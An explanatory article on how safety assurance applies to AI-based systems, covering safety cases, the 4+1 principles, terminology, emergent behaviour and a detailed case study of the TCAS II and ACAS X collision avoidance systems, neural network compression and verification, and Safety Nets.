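# Safety assurance of AI-based systems built by different methods and embedded in larger systems

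## What safety assurance is and why AI is hard to fit into it

Safety assurance is the work that engineers, operators and regulators do throughout a system's life to justify confidence that it meets its safety requirements. It is routine in aviation, railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where people cannot wait for accidents to show whether a design was good enough. In *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022) describe the product of this work as an argument. Test reports and design reviews become evidence for that argument only when someone has explained which safety requirement they support and why.

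AI is hard to fit into safety assurance for two reasons. First, "AI" is a loose name for several techniques, from hand-written rules to large language models, and the disciplines behind them count different things as evidence. Second, an AI component rarely works alone. It works with people and other machines in settings such as a car, a cockpit or a hospital ward, and some dangers appear only when it is used there.

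### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how a hazard differs from an accident. The Airbus A320 touched down in heavy rain, failed to slow in time and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. In Kelly's slides, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, the hazard is the aircraft travelling down the runway at about 170 knots without braking. The tail wind, the standing water and the embankment are part of the environment. Engineers can reduce the chance that an aircraft fails to brake, but they cannot control the weather.

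A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Certification is formal approval, by an authority or an authorised body, that a product meets set requirements. Some regulators certify a product when they accept its safety case, while others certify it when the developer has followed a prescribed process, so a certified product may have no written safety argument.

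Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, give a small example. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, describe a fault called key bounce: the software reads one keystroke as several, so that a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour and the pump runs at 100. Between 2005 and 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, received over 56,000 reports of trouble with infusion pumps of all kinds, about 1% of them deaths and 34% serious injuries. A safety argument against key bounce might run like this (the figures are invented):

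- Claim: key bounce will not make the pump run faster than the rate the nurse meant to enter.
- Reasoning: a bouncing contact closes again within a few milliseconds, and no finger can press the same key twice in under 50. Software that ignores repeats within 50 milliseconds therefore discards the bounces and keeps the real keystrokes. If a bounce still gets through, the nurse sees the rate on the screen and must confirm it before the pump starts.
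- Evidence: measurements of 100,000 key presses, in which the longest bounce lasted 12 milliseconds; a test in which the software discarded every simulated bounce; a trial in which nurses spotted a wrong rate on the confirmation screen 58 times out of 60.

The claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. The engineers may have measured new keypads when the ward has worn ones, or the nurses in the trial may have been more careful because someone was watching. An assessor reads a safety case largely to find such gaps between the evidence and the claim.

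### The 4+1 principles

Standards for safety-critical software differ a good deal between industries. Hawkins and colleagues, who worked at the University of York, looked for what they share and arrived at "4+1" principles:

1. Developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
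3. They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
4. They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that no requirement foresaw.
5. (The "+1".) They establish all of this with a degree of confidence that matches the software's contribution to the risk of the whole system.

In theory, a neural network could satisfy every principle, because the wording does not rule out AI and Hawkins and colleagues decline to prescribe particular verification techniques. But AI is hard to fit into the order of work that the principles presuppose, in which someone writes down what the software must do, someone builds it, and someone compares the two.

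The first principle is hard to apply to software that learns from examples. A useful safety requirement names a specific failure, such as reading one keystroke as two, because a tester cannot check a general demand for correctness. Such requirements are easy to write for a keypad, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why developers train software to recognise pedestrians from examples.

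The Warsaw landing illustrates the second principle. The high-level requirement was sound: spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft, must not deploy in the air. For the software, developers turned "on the ground" into measurable conditions. Spoilers needed either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and thrust reversers needed the weight. The crew had banked the aircraft for a crosswind that turned out to be a tail wind, so it landed on one side, and the wheel on the ground slid over the water without turning fast enough. The software worked to its specification and withheld the braking. An engineer can find such a fault by comparing the meanings of the two written statements. With a trained network, there are no written statements below "detect pedestrians" to compare. The next level down is a collection of labelled pictures,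 and Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues write in their 2023 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, that these specify the function only implicitly. The level below that is the network itself, which consists of millions of numbers.

The third principle needs a requirement precise enough to test against. Testers of the Mars Polar Lander did not stress its software with brief false touchdown signals, and the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down too early. A requirement to keep the engines on until touchdown is at least clear. For a learned component, the requirement is usually a permitted error rate, and someone must still specify which inputs that rate covers.

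The fourth principle relies on a design that an analyst can read, although it seems to suit AI best because it concerns behaviour that nobody specified. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false alerts and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly disregarded it. After a restart, the software no longer treated the accelerometer as faulty, and it began using it again when the backup failed. Anyone who studied the restart logic with failures in mind could have found this flaw. A neural network has no explicit restart logic that an analyst could study in this way. Hawkins and colleagues add that the standards give the least guidance on this principle, even for ordinary software.

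The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain illustrates the "+1". It has a computerised protection system and a hard-wired one that fails in different ways. Because the hard-wired system backs up the computerised one, engineers could accept less evidence about the software. The Boeing 777's flight computer has no such backup, so its makers had to supply triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. To decide how much evidence they need, engineers must know before they build how the software can fail and what will catch the failure. The Sizewell arrangement is also a natural model for AI, with a simple, checkable mechanism next to a component that nobody can check completely.

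### Where the behaviour comes from

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues group AI techniques by school of thought, and note that researchers have not agreed on a classification. Classifying components by how they get their behaviour is more useful for a safety argument.

In the oldest approach, experts write rules ("always stop in front of a stop sign") and a program applies them. The approach comes from deductive logic, in which a conclusion must be true if its premises are. An assessor can read every rule and search the set for contradictions and gaps. The first AI in safety-critical work was of this type. In the 1980s, knowledge-based programs detected faults in nuclear plants and reported them to the operators. However, deduction does not establish that the rules fit the world, and the Warsaw braking conditions did not, even though they were perfectly legible.

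In optimisation, engineers write a model of how the world responds to each action and assign a loss to each outcome. A solver then computes the actions with the lowest expected loss. This is the method of operations research, where the accepted proof is a theorem that the solution is the best available, or a bound on how far it can fall short. The proof applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. If a model of a braking train leaves out wet leaves on the rails, the solution is proven optimal only for rails without them.

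Machine learning belongs largely to statistics. An algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples. Practitioners then accept a low error rate on data not used in training as proof that the model works, assuming that future inputs will resemble that data. In safety engineering, the tolerable rate for the most critical functions is about one dangerous failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours, or one in 114,155 years, according to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, while machine-learning practitioners may call 99% accuracy excellent. The two figures have different units but can be roughly compared. A detector that judges ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, and at 99% accuracy 360 of them are wrong. Most of those errors may be harmless, but someone has to demonstrate that they are.

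Testing alone cannot close a gap of that size. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that probability down to 0.05 at λ = 10<sup>−9</sup>, which is about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours. This would take one machine about 340,000 years of continuous operation, or a fleet of a thousand about 340 years, and after any change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer be valid evidence.

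Evolutionary search generates a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a fitness function, keeps the better ones and makes the next generation from them by random change and recombination. Practitioners accept a high score as evidence if it recurs over many runs with different random starting points, but a design that exploits a flaw in the simulator can score as well as a sound one. Practitioners seldom have a proof that no better design exists, so it makes sense to treat the method separately from optimisation, although Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues classify it as optimisation.

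Generative models produce text, images or other data, and large language models are the best-known examples. Language modelling came out of linguistics and information theory. Developers train a network to predict the next fragment of a text, then adjust it using examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality. The field originally tested models by how well they predicted unseen text. Developers now also cite benchmark scores, human ratings and the results of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The lack of a specification is a bigger problem for generative models than for any other kind of AI, because users choose the task by typing a request after the developers have finished.

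Real products mix these methods. Silva Neto and colleagues describe a tool by Groza and colleagues for diagnosing two eye diseases. A neural network, a decision tree and a third learned model each classify an image of the retina, and written rules help settle disagreements between them. A safety case for that tool would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### One word: "validation"

Suppose a supplier tells a railway's safety assessor, "We validated the obstacle detector on 20,000 images." The supplier's data scientists mean that they used the images as a validation set, which TechTarget's *What is a validation set?* describes as data withheld from training that developers use to select and tune a model. They tried several versions of the detector and kept the one that did best on those images, so its score on them overstates how well it performs. Data scientists know this and keep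 a separate test set for the final estimate.

The assessor understands "validation" differently. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, explains that in safety engineering, verification checks whether the developers built the system right, and validation checks whether they built the right system. The assessor therefore takes the supplier to have shown that the detector suits this railway, with its curves, weather and braking distances. Tuning on 20,000 images does not show this, so the safety case has a gap even though both parties used the term accurately.

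The word "validation" causes further confusion. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, an article for regulatory professionals on American radiology rules, calls the data for comparing candidate models "tuning data", which avoids the problem. Silva Neto and colleagues use "validation datasets" for the inputs to a black-box test, which most data scientists would call test data. Hawkins and colleagues call the Warsaw fault a problem of requirements validation, meaning that nobody had established that the detailed requirement matched the intent of the general one. Jana Delfino of the FDA told BioWorld, in *Terminology still a sticking point in regulation of AI*, that regulators themselves hardly agree on the word.

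### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and that nobody would predict from the parts alone. Here, a system is complex when such interactions shape what it does. Safety researchers treat safety as emergent. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, safety is compact to describe at the level of the composed system but unwieldy to describe at the level of its components.

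For example, suppose every car in a column uses automatic cruise control that keeps a safe gap to the car in front but overreacts slightly, so that each car slows by 10% more than the one ahead. If the first car slows by 2 km/h, the twentieth car behind it slows by 2 × 1.1<sup>20</sup>, or about 13 km/h. In a longer column, the cars at the back come to a stop. Every car would pass a test on its own, but the danger depends on how many of them drive in a row.

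That differs from component failure, where a part stops working properly and testing it would reveal the fault, as with the Boeing's accelerometers. It also differs from a specification error, where the parts meet their specification but the specification is wrong. In the column, no controller has broken, and "keep a safe gap" is a reasonable requirement for one car.

The boundary with specification error is not sharp, because it depends partly on what engineers already knew to look for. Once an engineer has modelled the column, they can easily write a new requirement that each car must damp changes in speed, and a later accident of the same kind would then count as a specification error. The Warsaw accident could be classified either way. Hawkins and colleagues blame a requirement, but Kelly's list of conditions includes air traffic controllers who did not tell the pilots that the wind had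 shifted, and an investigator could fairly describe the accident as an interaction between controllers, crew, weather and braking logic.

AI systems have many parts that can interact in this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an established hazard analysis method to the most capable general-purpose models, lists the processes around a model: input filters, output monitors, identity checks, content moderation, and incident response. An analyst who examined each process separately could miss how they interact. For automated driving, Burton, McDermid, Garnett and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* that judging the remaining risk requires several disciplines.

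This difficulty also affects the safety argument. Assurance uncertainty is lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, takes the idea from Burton and Herd and traces it to the unpredictable environment, the system's partial observations of that environment, and the system's own complexity, each of which adds doubt about whether a safety claim holds. The paper then restates assurance uncertainty as residual risk. Engineers have long practice with residual risk, but the restatement blurs the difference between how safe a system is and how good the argument for its safety is. The pump with the worn keypads may be harmless, and the argument for its safety would still be bad. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, focus on the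 argument and claim only that a combination of extensions to existing practice "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

### The research literature

Silva Neto and colleagues at the University of São Paulo surveyed the field as of 26 August 2022. They searched five databases and found 5,090 publications, of which 329 dealt with the safety assurance of AI-based systems. They read all 329 in full and rated 144 as high quality. Those 144 are one team's selection, because the reviewers excluded preprints and based the rating partly on how much each work contributed to the review's aims.

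Of these, 54.2% concerned neural networks or deep learning. Only two dealt explicitly with building safety-critical AI from decision trees, which are chains of simple questions that a person can print out and follow. The count of two is narrow, since the review also describes a model of driving risk that Nahata and colleagues built from decision trees. Even so, researchers had concentrated on the methods that are hardest to inspect, which Silva Neto and colleagues regret. One could reply that researchers study what industry wants to install, and that a decision tree is little use for interpreting camera images.

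The review groups the work into five approaches:

- Black-box testing: run as many varied inputs as time allows, in simulation or in the field, and judge the outputs alone.
- Safety envelopes: surround the AI component with conventional logic that keeps the system's response within a range known to be safe.
- Fail-safe AI: design or train the component so that mathematics bounds its behaviour, or pair it with a proven controller that takes over.
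- Explainable AI with white-box analysis: make the model's reasoning legible, then inspect it.
- A safety process for the whole lifecycle: organise checks from the first requirements to retirement, often drawing on the other four approaches.

Most of the case studies report success, usually in simulation and by the people who devised the method. Several also have limitations. Meltz and Guterman drove an unmanned vehicle along a 100-metre course and found collisions in nearly 1% of scenarios, far too many for certification. Machin and colleagues built a safety envelope for a robot that works beside people, but the robot still violated some requirements in physical tests. Wang and colleagues proved a neural cruise controller safe as long as the uncertainty in its inputs stayed within a set interval, but it reached unsafe states outside that interval. Jia and colleagues studied AI advice on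 when to take intensive-care patients off a breathing tube, and concluded that explanations help but cannot ensure safety by themselves. Mock and colleagues set out a 12-step lifecycle for neural networks in driverless vehicles, but did not recommend techniques for any step or try the lifecycle on a case.

The search predates ChatGPT's release by three months and has no separate category for generative models. The later survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues has none either. They found that neural networks were the most common AI method in safety-critical products, but that no structured way of developing such products was generally accepted. They also noted that existing safety standards had not recommended AI techniques for this use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists system specification and code analysis among the basic tools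 of safety-critical design, and both tools assume that a person wrote down the system's behaviour.

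## Three ways to build aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems from written rules and from optimisation, and researchers have tried to compress the optimised version into neural networks. All three do the same job, so differences in the evidence for their safety come mostly from the method. A computer on board tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely within about a minute, tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude. This instruction is called a resolution advisory. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as the final layer of protection, since flight planning and air traffic control should already have kept the aircraft apart.

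### Written rules: TCAS II

Airliners today carry TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Its central test is a division. The computer measures the range to another aircraft from the time that aircraft's transponder takes to answer a radio signal, and it works out how fast the range is shrinking. The time to closest approach, written τ (tau), is then:

τ = range ÷ closing speed

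According to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, the τ threshold at which TCAS considers a resolution advisory ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude.

Suppose two airliners meet head-on at high altitude, each flying level at 450 knots, with one 200 feet below the other. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. At 12 nautical miles τ is 48 seconds, and TCAS alerts the pilots to the traffic but does not yet tell them to manoeuvre. At 8.75 nautical miles τ reaches 35 seconds, and TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how close the aircraft will pass. It would issue no advisory if the predicted gap were large enough, but 200 feet is too small.

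TCAS next chooses a direction. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with five seconds for the pilots to react, followed by a steady acceleration to 1,500 feet a minute. In the 35 seconds available, the aircraft can move about 710 feet up or down. A climb would put it 910 feet above the other aircraft, while a descent would take it through the other's altitude to 510 feet below. According to slides by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS aims for a vertical distance of 300 to 700 feet. If the target here is 700, only the climb achieves it. If both directions had worked, TCAS would have chosen the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude.

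Finally, TCAS picks the weakest advisory that achieves the target. "Do not descend" would leave the aircraft only 200 feet apart, so TCAS instructs the pilots to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio. The one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb".

Dividing range by closing speed works badly when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft flying almost side by side, half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots, have a τ of 180 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore adjusts the range in the calculation so that a very close aircraft sets off an alert even at a low closing speed. TCAS also has rules for withholding an advisory when the other aircraft's track is too uncertain, and for strengthening, weakening or reversing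 an advisory that the pilots are already following.

According to Stroeve, the part of the TCAS II standard that defines this rule-based logic runs to 744 pages of state charts. A state chart is a diagram in which each box is a condition the system can be in, such as "no advisory" or "climb", and each arrow is labeled with the test for moving from one box to another. Nobody can hold 744 pages in mind, but reviewers can check one box at a time. They can confirm that two arrows never apply at once, which would be a contradiction, and that an arrow or an explicit "stay here" always applies, so that there is no gap. Software can do much of this checking. An experienced pilot can also read a single threshold and dispute it.

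Reviewers can understand individual rules much more easily than the combined effect of a rule set this large. Katz and colleagues write that any change to the logic or its parameters can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Engineers therefore test the rules in simulation as well as reading them. In one stress test, an FAA centre simulated about 8.4 million encounters between pairs of aircraft, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed the results. The difficulty of predicting the effects of a change also made TCAS slow to improve. As skies grew busier, TCAS gave more unnecessary alerts, and even a small correction needed extensive analysis. The FAA began to support a successor at the start of the 2010s.

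### Optimisation: ACAS X

The successor is a family of systems called ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). ACAS Xa is meant to replace TCAS II in airliners, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. Their designers wrote a model of how encounters unfold and a scale of penalties, then had a computer work out the best advisory for every situation in the model instead of specifying each one themselves.

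The model is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. For the vertical advisories of ACAS X, Katz and colleagues describe them as follows:

- States, written s: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
- Actions, written a: the available advisories, including no advisory.
- A transition model, T(s′ | s, a): the probability that state s′ follows if the system takes action a in state s. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, following a bell curve, and the pilots respond after a random delay.
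- A reward function, R(s, a): a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there, so the state has to include the previous advisory.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever comes next, assuming that the system acts as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation puts this in symbols:

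Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s′ | s, a) × max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)

Q appears on both sides of the equation, so the computer solves it by working backwards in time. At the moment of closest approach there is either a collision or none, so the values of Q are known there. The computer uses them to calculate the values one step earlier, then the step before that, and so on. This is called dynamic programming.

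A small example with invented figures shows what it produces. A collision scores −1,000 points and an advisory scores −10. Ten seconds before the aircraft would meet, they are still close in altitude. Doing nothing carries a 5% chance of collision, so its value is −50. A climb cuts the chance to 0.1%, so its value is −10 − 1 = −11, and the computer selects the climb. Twenty seconds before the aircraft would meet, doing nothing has a 60% chance of the other aircraft drifting clear, which scores 0, and a 40% chance of leading to the state just described, which is worth −11. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × −11 = −4.4. Climbing immediately would remove all risk but score −10, so the computer selects waiting.

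Real ACAS X logic has the same feature. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may be best to wait until it is clear which one will end up higher. Waiting is one way optimisation avoids needless alerts, but whether it is the best choice depends heavily on the penalties. If the penalty for a collision in the example is 100,000 points instead of 1,000, the late climb is worth −110 and waiting is worth −44, so the computer climbs at twenty seconds. The aircraft behave as before, and the solution is optimal in both cases.

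### From the solution to a lookup table

Altitude and speed vary continuously, so the designers divide them into a grid. The computer solves the equation at every grid point and stores a value for each pair of state and advisory in a large table.

In flight, the system looks up the values for the current state, interpolates between neighbouring grid points and selects the advisory with the highest value. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states and weights the values for each by its probability. If there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is above and a 30% chance that it is below, the values for "above" get 70% of the weight. The system then applies further penalties that designers found hard to fit into the model. These penalties discourage, for example, a descent close to the ground, or a climb when the other aircraft has just sent "do not climb".

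Only the table is optimal, and only for the model on the grid. The averaging is a known shortcut that in effect assumes the uncertainty about the present state will vanish at the next step. Designers chose the further penalties separately. According to Stroeve, the designers of ACAS Xu also optimised vertical and horizontal advisories separately, because the combined problem was too large to solve. Nobody has therefore calculated the best manoeuvre in three dimensions.

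### What the published standard leaves out

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart publish the standards for these systems. The ACAS Xa standard defines 362 algorithms in the programming language Julia over 489 pages, and the ACAS Xu standard defines 582 over 764 pages. RTCA distributes the tables as separate files, 80 megabytes for Xa and 5 gigabytes for Xu. Stroeve reports that neither standard describes the decision model or the reward function the designers used to compute the tables.

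Katz and colleagues point out that a manufacturer using the table no longer has to translate complicated rules into code. It installs the table and writes the code to look up advisories, and it updates the system by installing a new table. An assessor can check precisely whether the product returns the advisories specified in the table.

It is harder to check whether the table is right. In the invented example, a reviewer who has only the table sees −4.4 for waiting and −10 for climbing, and cannot tell from these numbers whether the designers expected the other aircraft to drift clear or set a low penalty for collisions. Some correct entries look like mistakes. In the example that Katz and colleagues plot, the best action in a region just before a collision is no advisory, because by then neither a climb nor a descent would help. A reviewer could confirm this with the model, but without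 it could not rule out an error in the grid or a penalty that someone set too high. With TCAS II, a reviewer can at least find the rule and ask a pilot whether it makes sense.

The omission therefore breaks the chain required by the second of the 4+1 principles, in which each more detailed requirement preserves the intent of the one above. The upper-level requirement is to "prevent collisions without needless alerts", and the next published level is a file of numbers. Between the two, someone decided how many needless alerts to accept to prevent one collision, but that decision is missing from the published levels.

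One reply is that the development was not secret. Katz and colleagues describe the kinds of penalty, though not their sizes, and committees of regulators, manufacturers, operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions discussed how well the system performed. Another is that the reward function would explain less than it seems to. The designers spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X, simulating its performance and adjusting it again, so the penalties partly reflect what produced acceptable results and don't directly measure how bad each outcome is.

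Both replies have some merit, but publication would still let an outside team change an assumption, solve the problem again and see which advisories changed, which performance figures alone do not allow. Stroeve has a related worry that repeated adjustment can fit a system too closely to its designers' simulations, and he suspects this happened with ACAS Xa's handling of altimeter errors. He concludes that those who approve such a system should test it with different models from those used to develop it.

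### Squeezing the table into neural networks

The table for ACAS Xu is also inconveniently large, much more so than the 80-megabyte file for Xa. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a current flight management computer that has 512 megabytes of memory. Even a horizontal Xu table that designers had thinned out by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers therefore proposed training neural networks to reproduce the Xu table and installing the networks in its place.

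The early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five inputs to each network are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn and "clear of conflict". Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. All 45 together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that this is about a thousandth of the size of the table.

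Certified ACAS X runs on lookup tables, although some trade articles say it runs on a neural network. Katz and colleagues, who include Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the originators of the ACAS X approach, describe its logic as an "optimized numeric table" and mention networks only as a form of compression that recent work has explored. Stroeve, whose institute, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), helped to write working software from the standards for both Xa and Xu, describes table files in each case. The confusion probably arose because the prototype networks became a favourite test problem for researchers who verify neural networks, and people mistook those networks for the certified system.

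### Proving a property of a network

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is therefore always either "on" or "off", and in either state its output is a straight-line function of its input. A verifier can use this to prove that a property holds for every possible input, which testing cannot do.

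Take a toy network with one input, x, which says how far the other aircraft is to the left or right of straight ahead, on a scale from −2 to 2. It has two units:

- first unit = max(0, x + 1)
- second unit = max(0, x − 1)

The output y is the first unit minus the second, and it is the score for "no advisory". The score for "turn" is fixed at 2.5. The property to prove is that "turn" always wins, so the verifier looks for an x at which y is 2.5 or more. A crude estimate does not settle the matter. The first unit can be as high as 3 and the second as low as 0, so y might seem to reach 3. The verifier splits the problem into cases instead:

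| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 to −1 | 0 |
| on | off | −1 to 1 | x + 1, so at most 2 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2 |
| off | on | none, because x cannot be both below −1 and above 1 | none |

In every case y is at most 2, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x between −2 and 2.

Two units give four cases. One of the prototype networks has 300 units, which could give 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, made such problems manageable by splitting into cases only when necessary and discarding impossible combinations early. Christensen and colleagues say that it proved ten properties of the early Xu networks, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it suits limited regions of the input space better than a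 whole policy. Bak and Tran warn that rounding in computer arithmetic can undermine such proofs.

### Open-loop and closed-loop analysis

Bak and Tran quote one of the properties researchers check: if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will command a turn. This is an open-loop property, because it concerns a component's outputs for given inputs. A network could satisfy it and still cause a collision. For example, if the network alternated between left and right turns every second, it would always command a turn, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

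Closed-loop analysis examines how a system behaves when its outputs change its later inputs. Each turn moves the aircraft, and a second later the network receives the new position and may issue a different advisory. Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 networks were safe in closed-loop operation. They made the task easy by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory at once, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed.

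Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards. They first rounded positions to the nearest 500 feet, speeds to the nearest 100 feet a second and headings to the nearest 1.5 degrees, so that the networks had a finite number of inputs. They defined a collision as passing within 500 feet at the same altitude, and the rounding divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each advisory. They then ran the networks on those positions, kept the ones where the networks gave that advisory, and stepped back another second. If such a chain reaches ten nautical miles, where the system first becomes active, the networks can steer an encounter from there into a collision. If every chain ends before that distance, the rounded system is safe.

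Chains that reached ten miles usually turned up within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was slow, and the networks commanded a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but it was too late. A longer range might fix that. In a worse case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the other aircraft passed directly behind. At that point the other aircraft's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although it has hardly moved. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the switch.

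Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system is safe for part of the range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. With the original networks, a collision occurred just below that range, at 964 feet a second. Random simulation would easily have missed it. In Bak and Tran's runs with a changing difference in altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 0.07 collisions on average.

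The result is strong evidence that these particular networks are unsafe, since sensor noise and slow pilots would be unlikely to make them safer. It is weaker evidence about ACAS Xu, because the networks were an early prototype and Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same encounters. Compressing the table may have caused some of the collisions, and the original table may produce others.

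### Safety Nets

If the trouble is that a network does not quite match its table, engineers can find the mismatches and store corrections. This is the idea of a Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built two of them for simplified open-source systems, one with horizontal and one with vertical advisories, and published the code in 2026. They did it in three steps:

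1. Train networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run the networks on every grid point and compare each advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, store the table's advisory in a list of corrections.

In flight, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, the system uses the stored advisory; otherwise, it uses the network's. The advisory matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer.

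The method works because the table contains every possible input and its right answer, which is unusual in machine learning. Engineers can therefore train a Safety Net on the whole table and check it completely by testing it on the same data. This would be a serious mistake with a pedestrian detector, which has to handle images that were not in its training data.

Christensen and colleagues compare the results with the 4 gibibytes (GiB) that they say a table-based ACAS X needs, but that is the size of a different table, much larger than the small ones they compressed. Against 4 GiB, the horizontal Safety Net takes about 860 times less space, at 4.76 mebibytes (MiB), and the vertical one about 18 times less, at 222.83 MiB. A fairer comparison is with a plain array that stores a one-byte advisory for each grid point. The last line of the table below gives the size of this array, calculated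 from the number of points.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain array, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The plain array would give the same advisories in less memory, and without any network to certify. Much of the excess in the vertical system arises because the software uses about 280 bytes to store each correction. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a denser format would bring the total down to 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the array in the last line, but half a byte is enough to encode any of the nine possible advisories, and an array packed that way would need only 17.4 MiB. The experiment therefore shows that the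 construction works, but not yet that it saves memory.

It might do so on a full-sized table, where the networks would have more to compress. Christensen and colleagues say that they have not tried this and that their sizes should not be read as estimates for a certified ACAS X. Their horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 120 knots), while the standard allows up to 600 knots. It also covers ranges only up to 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 in the standard. On a comparable grid, each part of the full Xu problem would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in each part of their horizontal system. They expect a full-scale Safety Net to be considerably larger, and the error rate of its networks is unknown.

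The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The original logic interpolates between them, while the Safety Net rounds to the nearest one. Its horizontal grid has points at 40,000 and 48,000 feet and none between them, so it treats an aircraft 43,900 feet away as if it were nearly 4,000 feet closer. The grid's bearings are nine degrees apart. An earlier Safety Net, by Damour and colleagues in 2021, avoided this problem by dividing a small part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network throughout each box. It covered only one pair of speeds and aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous inputs for later work.

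Christensen and colleagues treat the table as correct, so their proof shows only that the Safety Net copies it faithfully. If the table turns an aircraft into another's path, the Safety Net will do the same. To rule that out, engineers would need a closed-loop analysis of the finished system. Bak and Tran's method might suit it, since a Safety Net already rounds its inputs to a finite grid, but the analysis would have to account for real sensors and real pilots instead of relying on their favourable assumptions.

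## Collision avoidance among aircraft, pilots and controllers

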